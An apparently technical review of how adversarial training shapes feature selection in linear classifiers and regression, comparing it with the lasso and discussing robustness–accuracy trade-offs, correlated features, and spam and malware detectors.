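The best standard classifier has weights equal to the class mean: 2 for the strong feature and 0.2 for each weak one. Its ratio without an attack is the length of that vector, √(4 + 100 × 0.04) = 2.83, which gives an accuracy of 99.8%. The l1 norm of the weights is 2 + 100 × 0.2 = 22, so the attack lowers the average margin from 8 to 8 − 0.25 × 22 = 2.5. The ratio falls to 2.5 / 2.83 = 0.88, and the accuracy falls to 81%.

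Soft-thresholding removes all hundred weak features, because their mean of 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.25. The robust classifier uses only the one remaining feature, and its accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7% without an attack and Φ(1.75) = 96.0% under attack. Compared with the standard classifier, that is about two percentage points lower on clean data and fifteen higher on attacked data.

A classifier that used only the hundred weak features would get 97.7% of clean examples right, the same as one that used only the strong feature. Under attack, its accuracy would fall to 31%, which is worse than guessing, because the attacker can cancel a weak feature's average effect by moving it 0.2, and can do this to all hundred at once. Canceling the strong feature's average effect would require moving it by 2.

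The table shows what happens with other budgets. The robust classifier in each row is the best one for that budget.

| Budget | Features used | Weak weight ÷ strong weight | Robust classifier, clean | Robust classifier, attacked | Standard classifier, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 101 | 0.100 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 0.10 | 101 | 0.053 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| 0.15 | 101 | 0.027 | 99.3% | 97.2% | 95.2% |
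| 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 97.7% | 96.4% | 89.8% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 97.7% | 96.0% | 81.2% |

At a budget of 0.15, adversarial training has moved weight away from the weak features, but the robust classifier still uses every feature, so the list of reasons for its decisions is no shorter. At 0.20, all hundred weak features drop out together because they are equally strong. If their strengths varied, they would drop out one by one as the budget grew.

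An l2 attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the change, has no such effect. Dobriban and colleagues show that the standard classifier in this kind of example is already the most robust against l2 attacks. If independent features have unequal variances, a formula in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives weights proportional to μⱼ / (σⱼ² + τ) for some constant τ. These weights are zero only where μⱼ is zero.

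### When robustness costs accuracy

The robust classifier in the last example lost little accuracy because its one strong feature predicted the label very well. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution where the loss of accuracy is larger and unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is normal with variance 1 and mean η·y, where η is small, on the order of 1/√d.

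With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature alone predicts the label little better than a coin toss. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01 around a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy on clean data will therefore rely on the weak features and largely ignore the first feature. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces the accuracy to 0.1%. A change of that size has almost no effect on the first feature, which is always 1 or −1.

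Tsipras and colleagues prove that this trade-off applies to every classifier, including neural networks with unlimited training data. If a classifier misclassifies a share δ of clean examples, it correctly classifies at most a share 19δ of attacked ones. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

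The number 19 arises because the attacker can make patients of one class look like patients of the other. When a healthy patient's first feature wrongly points to illness, a classifier has to let the weak features override the first to get the patient right. If the attacker shifts all the weak features by 2η for an ill patient whose first feature is correct, that patient's features follow the same distribution as the healthy patient's. A classifier that usually gets the healthy patient right therefore usually gets the ill one wrong. Patients of the second kind are 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as common, because the first feature is correct for 95% of patients and wrong for 5%.

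Tsipras and colleagues also show that if η is at least 4/√d, standard training of a support vector machine gives more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% against an attack with a budget of 2η. Adversarial training gives every weak feature zero weight, and the classifier is 95% accurate with or without an attack, as long as the attacker can't move the first feature by 1. The zero-weight condition implies the same zeros. The weak features have strength η and are independent given the label, so a training budget of η is already enough to remove them. The classifier keeps the first feature, which has a strength of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

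Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, use a version in which the first feature is also normal, with mean y. Suppose every feature has standard deviation 1/3, and there are 300 weak features with η = 0.1. With an attack budget of 0.2, the best standard classifier gets at most 0.1% of the attacked examples right, while a classifier that uses only the first feature gets 99.2% right. On clean data, the single-feature classifier is right 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier therefore loses much clean accuracy only when a classifier using the strong features alone would make many mistakes that the weak features could correct.

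Tao and colleagues' paper is mainly about tampering with training data, and one of its theorems illustrates how abrupt the threshold is. If someone strengthens each weak feature from η to η + ε before training, a training budget of η + ε removes all the weak features, and any smaller budget leaves all of them in use.

### Fives and sevens

Tsipras and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real images. They trained two linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, one with standard training and the other with adversarial training at ε = 0.2, on pixel values from 0 to 1. Both used the logistic loss and 100 passes over the data. The researchers plotted each pixel's weight against the absolute value of its average y·xⱼ.

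The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no relation to the label. Some of these weak relations may have arisen by chance in the sample. The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label was below a threshold, which Tsipras and colleagues expected to be roughly ε. At that threshold, if the two digits are about equally common, a pixel needs an average brightness that differs by at least about 0.4 between 5s and 7s to get any weight, which rules out most of the image.

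| Training | Clean accuracy, training images | Attacked accuracy, training images | l1 norm of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 98.4% | 13.7% | 41.1 |
| Adversarial | 94.1% | 76.1% | 13.7 |

The published test results contain an error. They give the adversarially trained classifier an accuracy of 70.05% on clean images and 74.65% on attacked ones, but accuracy can't be higher under attack, since an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The number 13.69 also appears both as the standard classifier's accuracy on attacked images and as the adversarially trained classifier's l1 norm, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. Even if the l1 norm is correct, the plot of weights is better evidence of feature selection, though it covers only one pair of digits at one attack budget.

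In a second experiment, Tsipras and colleagues ranked the pixels by how strongly they relate to the label and trained a classifier on only the top ones, without adversarial training. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. With few pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Discarding the weak pixels may therefore work at least as well as adversarial training for getting a short list of robust features for a linear model.

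Chalasani and colleagues give several reasons to prefer adversarial training anyway. Discarding weak features doesn't guarantee robustness, and the engineer has to prepare the data again for every threshold. Discarding features is also awkward when a feature is a category and only some of its many possible values are uninformative. Apart from the missing guarantee, these arguments are about convenience, and they don't suggest that adversarial training chooses better features.

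### A single training step

The results so far describe the best possible weights. Chalasani and colleagues instead analyse how the weights change during training, because they found the final solution too hard to characterise in general. They consider stochastic gradient descent, which at each step draws one example at random, attacks it, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the attacked example.

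Their theorem is about a group of features that are independent of all the other features once the label is known. Within the group, features may depend on each other. The loss must be convex and must never increase with the margin, as is true of the logistic and hinge losses. Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i, with its sign, and let r̄ be the average slope of the loss on attacked examples. The theorem has two parts:

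- If all weights in the group are zero, the expected change in weight i is r̄·aᵢ, times the learning rate.
- Otherwise, the expected change in the size of the weights, averaged over the group, is at most r̄(A − ε), times the learning rate.

Here A is the group's average strength. In both averages, each feature is counted in proportion to the current size of its weight, and in A, a strength is negative if the weight has the wrong sign. The second part means that a group shrinks if its average strength is below ε, and shrinks faster the further the average is below ε.

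Suppose a group has two features with strengths 0.2 and 0.1 and weights 0.3 and −0.1. The second weight has the wrong sign, so A = (0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.125. With ε = 0.25 and r̄ = 0.4, the average change is at most 0.4 × (0.125 − 0.25) = −0.05 times the learning rate. In standard training with the same r̄, the limit would be +0.05 times the learning rate, so the group could grow.

The theorem gives an upper limit rather than an exact value because the slope of the loss depends on the features. On examples where a feature supports the correct answer, the margin is larger, so the slope is smaller or the same. The examples that would make the feature's weight grow therefore have less influence on training. This effect disappears as the weights approach zero, and the limit becomes exact. If a group's average strength is above ε, its weights therefore grow when they are small enough,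 but may stop growing or shrink once they are larger.

The result describes the average change in a group of weights over one step, which is narrower than saying that adversarial training removes weak features. An individual weight in a shrinking group may still grow, and a group that shrinks on average need not reach zero. By the first part of the theorem, a weight that is exactly zero moves off zero at the next step, however large ε is. The attacker gains nothing from changing a feature with zero weight, so the penalty is absent for that step.

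For example, suppose a single feature has a strength of 0.1, the budget is 0.25, and r̄ times the learning rate stays at 0.04. If each update equals its expected value, the weight goes from 0 to 0.004, −0.002, 0.012, 0.006 and back to 0, then repeats the cycle. A smaller learning rate keeps the weight closer to zero, but the weight still doesn't settle there. Plain gradient descent may therefore produce weights that are only approximately sparse, even when the best weights contain exact zeros. To get exact zeros, an engineer can use an algorithm with a soft-thresholding step or set the tiny weights to zero afterwards.

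Under the same independence assumption, if the whole group has zero weight, the slope of the loss on an example is independent of the group's features given the label. The loss-weighted average for each feature in the group then equals its strength. So by the zero-weight condition, if an optimal classifier exists and every feature in the group has a strength of at most ε, there is an optimal classifier that leaves out the entire group.

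Chalasani and colleagues extend their theorem to more than two classes by assuming that all features are independent given the label and that the data meet a further technical condition. Images rarely come close to such independence. In a picture of a 7, a dark pixel in the middle of a stroke usually has dark neighbours, and the position of one stroke affects where the others are. The whole image is the only group of pixels sure to satisfy the conditions of the two-class theorem. Applied to that group, the theorem shows when the l1 norm shrinks on average, but not which pixels lose their weight.

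## How far adversarial training can be trusted to select features

When features are independent given the label, a feature's strength determines whether a robust linear classifier keeps it. Real features are rarely independent, and statisticians have long studied how the lasso behaves when features are dependent. According to *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), Robert Tibshirani introduced the lasso in 1996 for linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Adversarial training for regression is nearly the same method, so it shares many of the lasso's strengths and weaknesses.

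### The lasso and adversarial regression

If a model predicts w·x for an example whose true outcome is y, the residual is r = y − w·x. The lasso minimises

average of r² + λ‖w‖₁

An l-infinity attacker can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction, and will move it away from the true outcome. Adversarial training with squared error therefore minimises

average of (|r| + ε‖w‖₁)²

which we can expand to

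average of r² + 2ε‖w‖₁ × (average of |r|) + ε²‖w‖₁²

The middle term is a lasso penalty that grows with the model's errors, as in Zuo's result for one-layer models.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared lasso with l-infinity adversarial training on data from 442 diabetes patients. Both models predicted a disease progression score from age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood measurements. The researchers fitted the models over a wide range of the lasso penalty λ and the attack size ε, and plotted each weight against the l1 norm of all the weights. The two sets of curves are almost indistinguishable, and in both the weights reach exactly zero one after another.

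The diabetes scores are all positive, the features are centred and the model has no constant. If the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds the true score, every residual is positive, and the average of |r| equals the average score for all such weights. The adversarial loss then depends only on the average squared residual and the l1 norm, and increases with both, so for any budget some lasso penalty λ gives the same weights. Ribeiro and colleagues prove this, and show that the two methods agree approximately on other data if the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. Given unlimited data, they agree exactly if the features and the outcome are centred and jointly normal, because the average of |r| is then always 0.80 times the root-mean-square residual.

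In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) found no clear earlier statement that l-infinity training makes linear regression sparse, although several researchers they wrote to seemed to expect this result.

### Budgets that are too large or too small

A large enough budget sets every weight to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues show that this happens exactly when, for every feature j,

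ε ≥ |sum of xⱼy| / (sum of |y|)

Suppose three patients have outcomes of 2, −1 and 1, and their values of a single feature are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. The products of outcome and feature value add up to 1.3, and the absolute values of the outcomes add up to 4, so any budget of at least 1.3 / 4 = 0.325 removes the feature. For the lasso, the threshold is λ = 2 × 1.3 / 3 ≈ 0.87. If the clinic recorded the outcome in units a tenth as large, the lasso threshold would rise to about 8.7, but the budget threshold would still be 0.325.

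A model with more features than training examples can usually fit the examples exactly in many ways. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training with any budget below some positive threshold selects the exact fit with the smallest l1 norm. For example, take one patient with an outcome of 1 and features (2, 1). The weights (0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.2) both fit exactly, but the first pair has the smaller l1 norm, 0.5 against 0.6. As w₁ rises from zero to 0.5, the absolute error |r| falls at a rate of 2 and the penalty ε‖w‖₁ rises at a rate of ε, where ε is the budget. Their sum is therefore smallest at the exact fit when the budget is below 2, and at zero weight when the budget is above 2. The lasso weight changes gradually instead, following 0.5 − λ/8, and reaches 0.5 only when λ is zero.

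With n training examples, at least one of the exact fits with the smallest l1 norm has at most n nonzero weights. A model can therefore discard nearly all of 50,000 features and still fit all the noise in its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested such fits on wheat genetic data. With 1,000 features, lasso and adversarial training, both well tuned, predicted a plant trait much better than the exact fit, but the difference became small as the number of features grew.

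Stefansson and colleagues extend both thresholds to their whole family of attackers, which has the square-root lasso at one end. Like adversarial training, the square-root lasso switches abruptly to an exact fit, but typically at a larger budget.

### Setting the budget without knowing the noise

Suppose the outcome is a fixed linear function of the features plus random noise. To avoid fitting the noise, the lasso needs a λ proportional to the noise level, which people rarely know. Adversarial training adjusts by itself, because noisier outcomes lead to larger residuals and the residuals multiply the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues derive a limit on the prediction error that holds whenever ε exceeds three times

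(largest |sum of xⱼ × noise| over all features j) / (sum of |noise|)

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required budget stays the same. If the noise is normally distributed and the features are limited in size, a budget proportional to √(log p / n) is enough, where p is the number of features and n is the number of examples.

Stefansson and colleagues prove the same for their whole family. With such budgets, the squared prediction error falls at least as fast as 1/√n. It falls as fast as 1/n if few true weights are nonzero and the features meet the restricted eigenvalue condition, which requires that they not be too close to interchangeable. In their simulations, the error fell at the faster rate with ten independent features, five of them relevant, and at the slower rate with two correlated features.

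Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, use the theory to set a default budget. They simulate standard normal noise many times, calculate the ratio above for each simulation, and take the 95th percentile. If the outcome were pure noise, this budget would remove every feature about 95% of the time, by the condition for all-zero weights. For 442 patients and ten uncorrelated features with a standard deviation of 1, the default is about 0.17.

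They also wrote faster algorithms, which finished in under five minutes on genome data from 504 lines of wheat. A general-purpose solver had not finished after a day. The model with the default budget had an R² of 0.35, meaning it explained 35% of the variation in the outcome. A lasso had an R² of 0.38 when λ was chosen by cross-validation, which tests many values on held-out data. When the researchers attacked the test data of seven other datasets with a budget of 0.2, adversarial training did better than the lasso on all seven. The difference was small for diamond prices (an R² of 0.64 against 0.61) and large for the ages of abalone (0.18 against −0.37, where a negative R² is worse than always predicting the average).

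A default budget would be especially useful for selecting features, because cross-validation often makes the lasso keep too many variables. But R² measures prediction, and two models can predict equally well with different features. Ribeiro and colleagues' 2023 paper left for future work the question of whether adversarial training selects the right features.

### Exact zeros in large samples

Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, study feature selection in linear regression, logistic regression and related models. They assume that the data come from a model with fixed true weights, some of them zero, and let the number of examples n grow. If the attack can change each feature by at most η/√n, for some constant η, then even in the limit, adversarial training has a positive probability of giving exactly zero weight to features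 whose true weight is zero. Training against attacks bounded in an ℓp norm, with p strictly between 1 and infinity, lacks this property because the corresponding penalty has no corner where a single weight passes through zero. *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation* (2026) extends the result to precision matrices, which record which pairs of variables remain related when all the others are held fixed.

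The probability that an irrelevant feature gets exactly zero weight can be positive but small. One of Xie and Huo's simulations has ten independent, standard normal features with true weights of 1, 0.8, −0.4 and seven zeros. Here, their theorem implies that an irrelevant feature gets exactly zero weight when a standard normal variable is between −0.80η and 0.80η. The table gives the resulting probabilities for large n.

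| Budget | A given irrelevant feature gets zero weight | All seven get zero weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/√n | 58% | 2% |
| 2/√n | 89% | 44% |
| 3/√n | 98% | 89% |

The noise level doesn't affect these percentages, and neither does collecting more data.

Xie and Huo also prove that ordinary adversarial training selects the wrong set of features with a probability that doesn't approach zero as the number of examples, n, grows. They state this for budgets that shrink at any rate, which is too strong. In this simulation, a budget of 1/n^(1/3) shrinks more slowly than the sampling noise, as if η in the table kept growing, and the probability of selecting exactly the right three features approaches 100%. But this budget also shrinks the estimated weights of those features. With 1,000 examples, the distance between the estimated and true weights was 0.24 for this budget, 0.05 for 1/√n and 0.03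 for 1/n.

The proposed solution, adaptive adversarial training, avoids most of this trade-off. It fits a standard model first, then divides each feature's budget by the size of its weight in that model. With ε = 0.05, a feature whose weight in the standard model is 1 gets a budget of 0.05, and one whose weight is 0.01 gets a budget of 5. The probability of selecting the right set approaches 100%, and in the simulation the distance from the true weights was also about 0.03.

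In all these results, the attack budget ε goes to zero as the sample grows. Anyone defending a model against a real attacker has to base ε on what the attacker can do, which doesn't depend on the sample size. With a fixed ε, the weights stay distorted however large the sample is, and features with small but real effects may disappear.

### Correlated features

If features are correlated, the lasso may keep an irrelevant one however much data it has. The requirement for avoiding this is called the irrepresentable condition. We can check it by using ordinary linear regression to predict an irrelevant feature from the relevant ones, reversing the sign of each coefficient whose feature has a negative true weight, and adding up the coefficients. The sum must be between −1 and 1, inclusive, and strictly between them for the lasso to select correctly from noisy data.

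For example, let y = x₁ + x₂ plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1. A third feature, x₃, equals 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ plus its own noise, so it adds nothing once the model has x₁ and x₂. The coefficients add up to 1.2, which violates the condition. Suppose the lasso used only x₁ and x₂, and the penalty shrank both weights to 0.9. The residual would then contain 0.1(x₁ + x₂), whose covariance is 0.10 with each of x₁ and x₂ but 0.12 with x₃. A little weight on x₃ would therefore reduce the error more than the same weight on either of the others, so the best lasso model includes x₃. If the true weight of x₂ were −1, the sum would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the lasso would leave x₃ out.

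For jointly normal data, adversarial regression gives the same weights as the lasso for some λ, so it makes the same mistake.

In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) prove that a version of the lasso is the best defence against an attacker who can change all the values of a feature across the training set, as long as the list of changes has a Euclidean length of at most c. They also prove that a feature can get zero weight if some allowed change would make it irrelevant. This happens, for instance, when the feature is nearly uncorrelated with the outcome and with every combination of the features that the model keeps. A zero weight therefore shows only that the model can do without the feature under such an attack, and the feature may still be relevant.

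### Duplicated features and stability

Suppose the clinic enters the same blood measurement twice by accident. Only the total weight on the two copies affects the score, and the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have an l1 norm of 2. All three pairs are therefore equally good for the lasso and for adversarial training, and the details of the algorithm determine which one it returns. We therefore can't infer anything about a copy from its zero weight. A penalty on the squared weights would break the tie, because it equals 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for the other two pairs.

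Near-duplicate features are a bigger problem, because a trivial difference between them can determine which one the model keeps. Xu and colleagues prove that an algorithm that encourages sparsity cannot be stable. An algorithm is stable in this sense if leaving out any one training example changes the loss on any possible new example by at most a bound that goes to zero as the training set grows.

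With an l1 penalty, a single patient can determine which of two almost identical measurements a model uses. Suppose both measurements equal the outcome for 999 patients, and the last patient has an outcome of 1, a first measurement of 1 and a second measurement of 0. For a given total weight of up to 1, the l1 norm and the errors on the 999 patients don't depend on how the model divides the weight. The error on the last patient is smallest when the first measurement gets all the weight, so with a small penalty the weights are about (1, 0). If we swap that patient's two measurements, the weights become about (0, 1), and the prediction for a new patient with measurements of 3 and −3 changes from about 3 to about −3. The same would happen with a million patients. With a squared penalty, the two weights would be almost equal in either case, and the difference between them would shrink as the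 number of patients grew.

Stability in this sense concerns the worst case, such as a patient with measurements of 3 and −3, who would be very unusual in this clinic. Xu and colleagues prove in the same paper that the lasso's average prediction error still approaches the lowest possible for a linear model as the amount of data grows. The instability therefore matters more to someone who reads the list of selected features than to someone who only needs predictions.

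Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, tried to make the list of selected features more reproducible. LassoNet is a neural network in which each feature also has a direct linear connection to the output. A penalty sets some of these connections to zero, and a feature whose connection is zero can't enter the rest of the network either. Huang and colleagues train LassoNet on a mixture of clean and attacked examples, using an attack that limits the l2 norm of the change. LassoNet's penalty still selects the features, so the experiments test whether adversarial training improves another method's selection.

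On coloured images of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised the overlap between the features selected in separate training runs from 0.46 to 0.52, with about 97% of the features dropped in both cases. Overlap here is the number of features that two runs shared divided by the number that at least one of them selected. The relation between colour and digit was different in the test images than in the training images, and adversarial training raised test accuracy from 47.3% to 51.7%. On six standard datasets with 50 features each, accuracy was 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points higher than with plain LassoNet.

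The results on medical data are less consistent. Huang and colleagues screened for lung cancer using 87 samples, with 1,264 measurements of scattered light for each. They kept 20% of the samples, about 17, for testing.

| Features kept | Plain LassoNet, test accuracy | Adversarial LassoNet, test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 120 | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| About 250 | 62.1% | 76.4% |

Adversarial training improved results with the longer list but made them much worse with the shorter one. Huang and colleagues suggest that when few features are allowed, it may remove some that are predictive but sensitive to attacks. With so few test samples, chance could also explain much of the difference. The paper also gives two specificities (the share of healthy samples classified correctly) for the plain model with 119 features, 77.8% and 58.6%. The 77.8% must be a mistake, because the accuracy of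 72.1% should lie between the specificity and the 85.7% sensitivity.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Even without duplicates, and with unlimited data, a robust classifier may keep a feature that has no relation to the label. Suppose the clinic's measuring machine drifts from day to day. The first feature is the patient's reading, and the second is the reading for an empty test tube:

x₁ = y + n

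x₂ = n

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the drift n is a standard normal variable independent of y. On its own, x₂ predicts the label no better than chance, and its strength is zero. But x₁ − x₂ equals y exactly, so the weights (1, −1) classify every clean example correctly.

With these weights the margin is always 1, and an attack lowers it by 2ε. The classifier is therefore always right when ε is below 0.5 and always wrong when it is above. A classifier that uses x₁ alone has a margin of 1 + y·n, which the attack lowers by ε, so its accuracy is Φ(1 − ε).

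| Budget | Accuracy under attack, weights (1, −1) | Accuracy under attack, weights (1, 0) | Best robust weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 84% | (1, −1) |
| 0.25 | 100% | 77% | (1, −1) |
| 0.45 | 100% | 71% | (1, −1) |
| 0.55 | 0% | 67% | (1, 0) |
| 0.75 | 0% | 60% | (1, 0) |

Intermediate weights don't help. With weights (1, −b), where b is between 0 and 1, the accuracy is Φ of

(1 − ε(1 + b)) / (1 − b)

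This ratio increases with b when ε is below 0.5 and decreases when ε is above 0.5. The best weight on x₂ therefore jumps from −1 to 0 as ε passes 0.5.

The zero-weight condition gives the same threshold for adversarial training with the logistic loss. Suppose the model uses only x₁. Because x₁ has a nonzero weight, the loss-weighted average of y·x₁ must equal ε. For every patient, y·x₂ is 1 less than y·x₁, so the loss-weighted average of y·x₂ is ε − 1. For x₂ to have zero weight, this average must be between −ε and ε, which requires ε to be at least 0.5. The rule that a feature with a strength below ε gets zero weight doesn't apply here, because the two features share the drift and so are not independent given the label. That rule would have removed x₂ at any budget.

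The weight of −1 on x₂ is useful for the calculation but misleading as an explanation of the diagnosis. A doctor might conclude from it that a low reading for the empty tube indicates illness. The zero weight at larger budgets is also misleading because it suggests that x₂ is useless, when removing x₂ lowers accuracy on clean data from 100% to 84%. Methods that select the features of the true model, such as Xie and Huo's adaptive training, wouldn't remove x₂ at small budgets either, because the equation y = x₁ − x₂ contains it.

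Neuroscientists often meet this problem when they predict a person's mental state or abilities from brain recordings. Stefan Haufe and colleagues warned in 2014 against interpreting the weights of such linear models directly. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* illustrates the warning with nearly the same example. One brain connection equals the target minus the effect of head motion, another equals the effect of motion alone, and the perfect model adds the two, giving each a weight of 1. According to *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, models of brain recordings often give weight to places with no relevant signal because this cancels noise those places share with others.

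Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to calculate the covariance between each feature and the model's output. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* notes that this covariance is close to zero for the feature that contains only noise. In the clinic example, the model with weights (1, −1) outputs y, which has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the empty tube correctly appears unrelated to the disease.

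The robust model with weights (1, 0), however, outputs x₁ itself. This output has covariance 2 with x₁ and 1 with x₂ because it now includes the drift. The empty tube therefore appears to matter, although the model never uses its reading.

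## How sparsity depends on the attack and on the coordinates

Robust training gives some features zero weight in a linear classifier because the attacker can change every feature at once, and changing one doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others. If the attacker must choose which features to change, robust training may keep every feature, or even spread the weight evenly over all of them.

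### One example, three attacks

An l2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the change, and an l1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes to all features. An l1 attacker does the most damage to a linear classifier by using the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight. The penalty is therefore the budget times that absolute weight, which is the l-infinity norm of the weights. For an l2 attack, the penalty is the budget times the l2 norm of the weights.

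*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates a theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues that gives the best weights for all three attacks when two classes are equally common and their features are normally distributed. The attacker moves the two class averages as close together as the budget allows, and the classifier uses the gap that remains. If the features are independent given the label and have variance 1, the best weights are proportional to that gap.

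Suppose the clinic's three measurements are of this kind, with strengths of 2, −1 and 0.5. The best standard classifier then has the weights (2, −1, 0.5), as in the first blood example. The attacks leave different gaps:

- An l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.5 takes 0.5 off every strength and leaves (1.5, −0.5, 0).
- An l2 attack with a budget of 1 shortens the whole vector but keeps its proportions, so the best weights are still (2, −1, 0.5).
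- An l1 attack with a budget of 2 cuts down the strongest features first. It takes 1.5 off the first and 0.5 off the second, and leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

| Weights | Clean accuracy | l-infinity attack, 0.5 | l2 attack, 1 | l1 attack, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.5, −0.5, 0) | 98.7% | 94.3% | 88.8% | 62.4% |
| (2, −1, 0.5) | 98.9% | 93.7% | 90.2% | 70.7% |
| (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 97.8% | 87.6% | 84.6% | 80.7% |

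Only the l-infinity attack removes a feature. The sparse classifier it produces is the worst of the three against the l1 attack, because most of its score depends on the first measurement.

The same pairs of attack and penalty appear when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) studies which classifier withstands the largest attack budget without misclassifying any training example. A very small l1 penalty finds the best classifier against l-infinity attacks, an l2 penalty the best against l2 attacks, and a penalty on the largest weight the best against l1 attacks. The training algorithm can have the same effect without a penalty. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, converges to the best classifier against l-infinity attacks, while ordinary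 gradient descent converges to the best against l2 attacks. In tests on artificial data, the differences between methods grew with the ratio of features to training examples.

An engineer can also add a penalty to adversarial training. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) analysed this for normally distributed features when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of features. It found that using the dual of the attack norm as the penalty can give much better accuracy and robustness than the alternatives. When data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the attack gets larger.

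For some data distributions, no classifier can resist both l-infinity and l1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, which has a reliable first feature and many weak ones. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, a classifier that uses only the first feature keeps its 95% accuracy under the l-infinity attack. An l1 attack with a budget of 2 reduces its accuracy to zero, because it can turn a 1 into a −1. The l1 attack barely affects a classifier that averages the weak features, but the l-infinity attack makes that classifier almost always wrong.

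Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time. Suppose an l-infinity attacker shifts all the weak features of the ill patients to the healthy average, and an l1 attacker flips the first feature of the healthy patients. The two groups then have the same distribution, so any label the classifier gives a patient is wrong for one of the groups.

### Spam filters and malware detectors

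Attackers who can change only a few features are common in computer security. A spammer can swap some words but has to keep the message readable, and someone who hides malicious code in a file needs the code to keep working.

Demontis and colleagues tested linear classifiers against such attackers. They relied on Xu and colleagues' result linking each attack to a penalty, and varied the penalty of a support vector machine instead of training on attacked examples. Their spam filter had 200 features, each recording whether a certain word was in the email, and the attacker could add or remove words. Their detector of malicious PDF files used 114 keyword counts as features, and the attacker could only add keywords. For each task they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples, used half for training, and repeated the experiment five times.

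The classifier with a penalty on its largest weight resisted best in both tasks. This penalty makes it cheap to raise every weight to the level of the largest, so the attacker has to change many words to have much effect. But the classifier is not sparse, which matters on a phone or another small device. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed an octagonal penalty, named after its shape in two dimensions:

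(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ × (largest absolute weight)

Every weight carries a penalty of 1 − ρ per unit, so features that help too little get zero weight. The largest weight carries an extra penalty of ρ per unit, which favors spreading weight evenly over the remaining features. Raising ρ from near 0 to near 1 therefore moves the weights from sparse to even. In the experiments, the octagonal classifier had far more zeros than the evenly weighted one and still resisted attacks reasonably well. The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because the score used to choose each classifier's settings rewarded even weights and zeros as well as accuracy.

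Later work on Android malware shows how this affects explanations. Drebin, a well-known detector, has more than a million possible features, such as the permissions an app requests. It explains each warning by listing the features that contributed most to it. A more robust version called Sec-SVM caps the size of every weight. According to *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), attackers need about ten times as many changes to get malware past Sec-SVM as past Drebin.

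*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) compared a robust model, Sec-SVM, with a nonlinear support vector machine on an app that secretly sends expensive text messages. Each feature's attribution was its gradient multiplied by its value. For the nonlinear model, the largest attribution was 10.4% of the total, and seven features made up half of the total. For Sec-SVM, the largest was 3.5%, so at least fifteen features are needed to make up half. Sensible features, such as permission to send text messages, had high attributions in both models.

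Melis and colleagues also found that, for a given model, the apps with the most even attributions were usually the hardest to disguise. The correlations between evenness and robustness were roughly 0.5 to 0.9 on the older of two datasets. On the newer one they varied more and were as low as 0.1 for one linear model. The evenness of the plain input gradient was not a useful predictor of robustness, because the gradient is the same for every app in a linear model, and in the nonlinear model its evenness was negatively correlated with robustness on the newer data.

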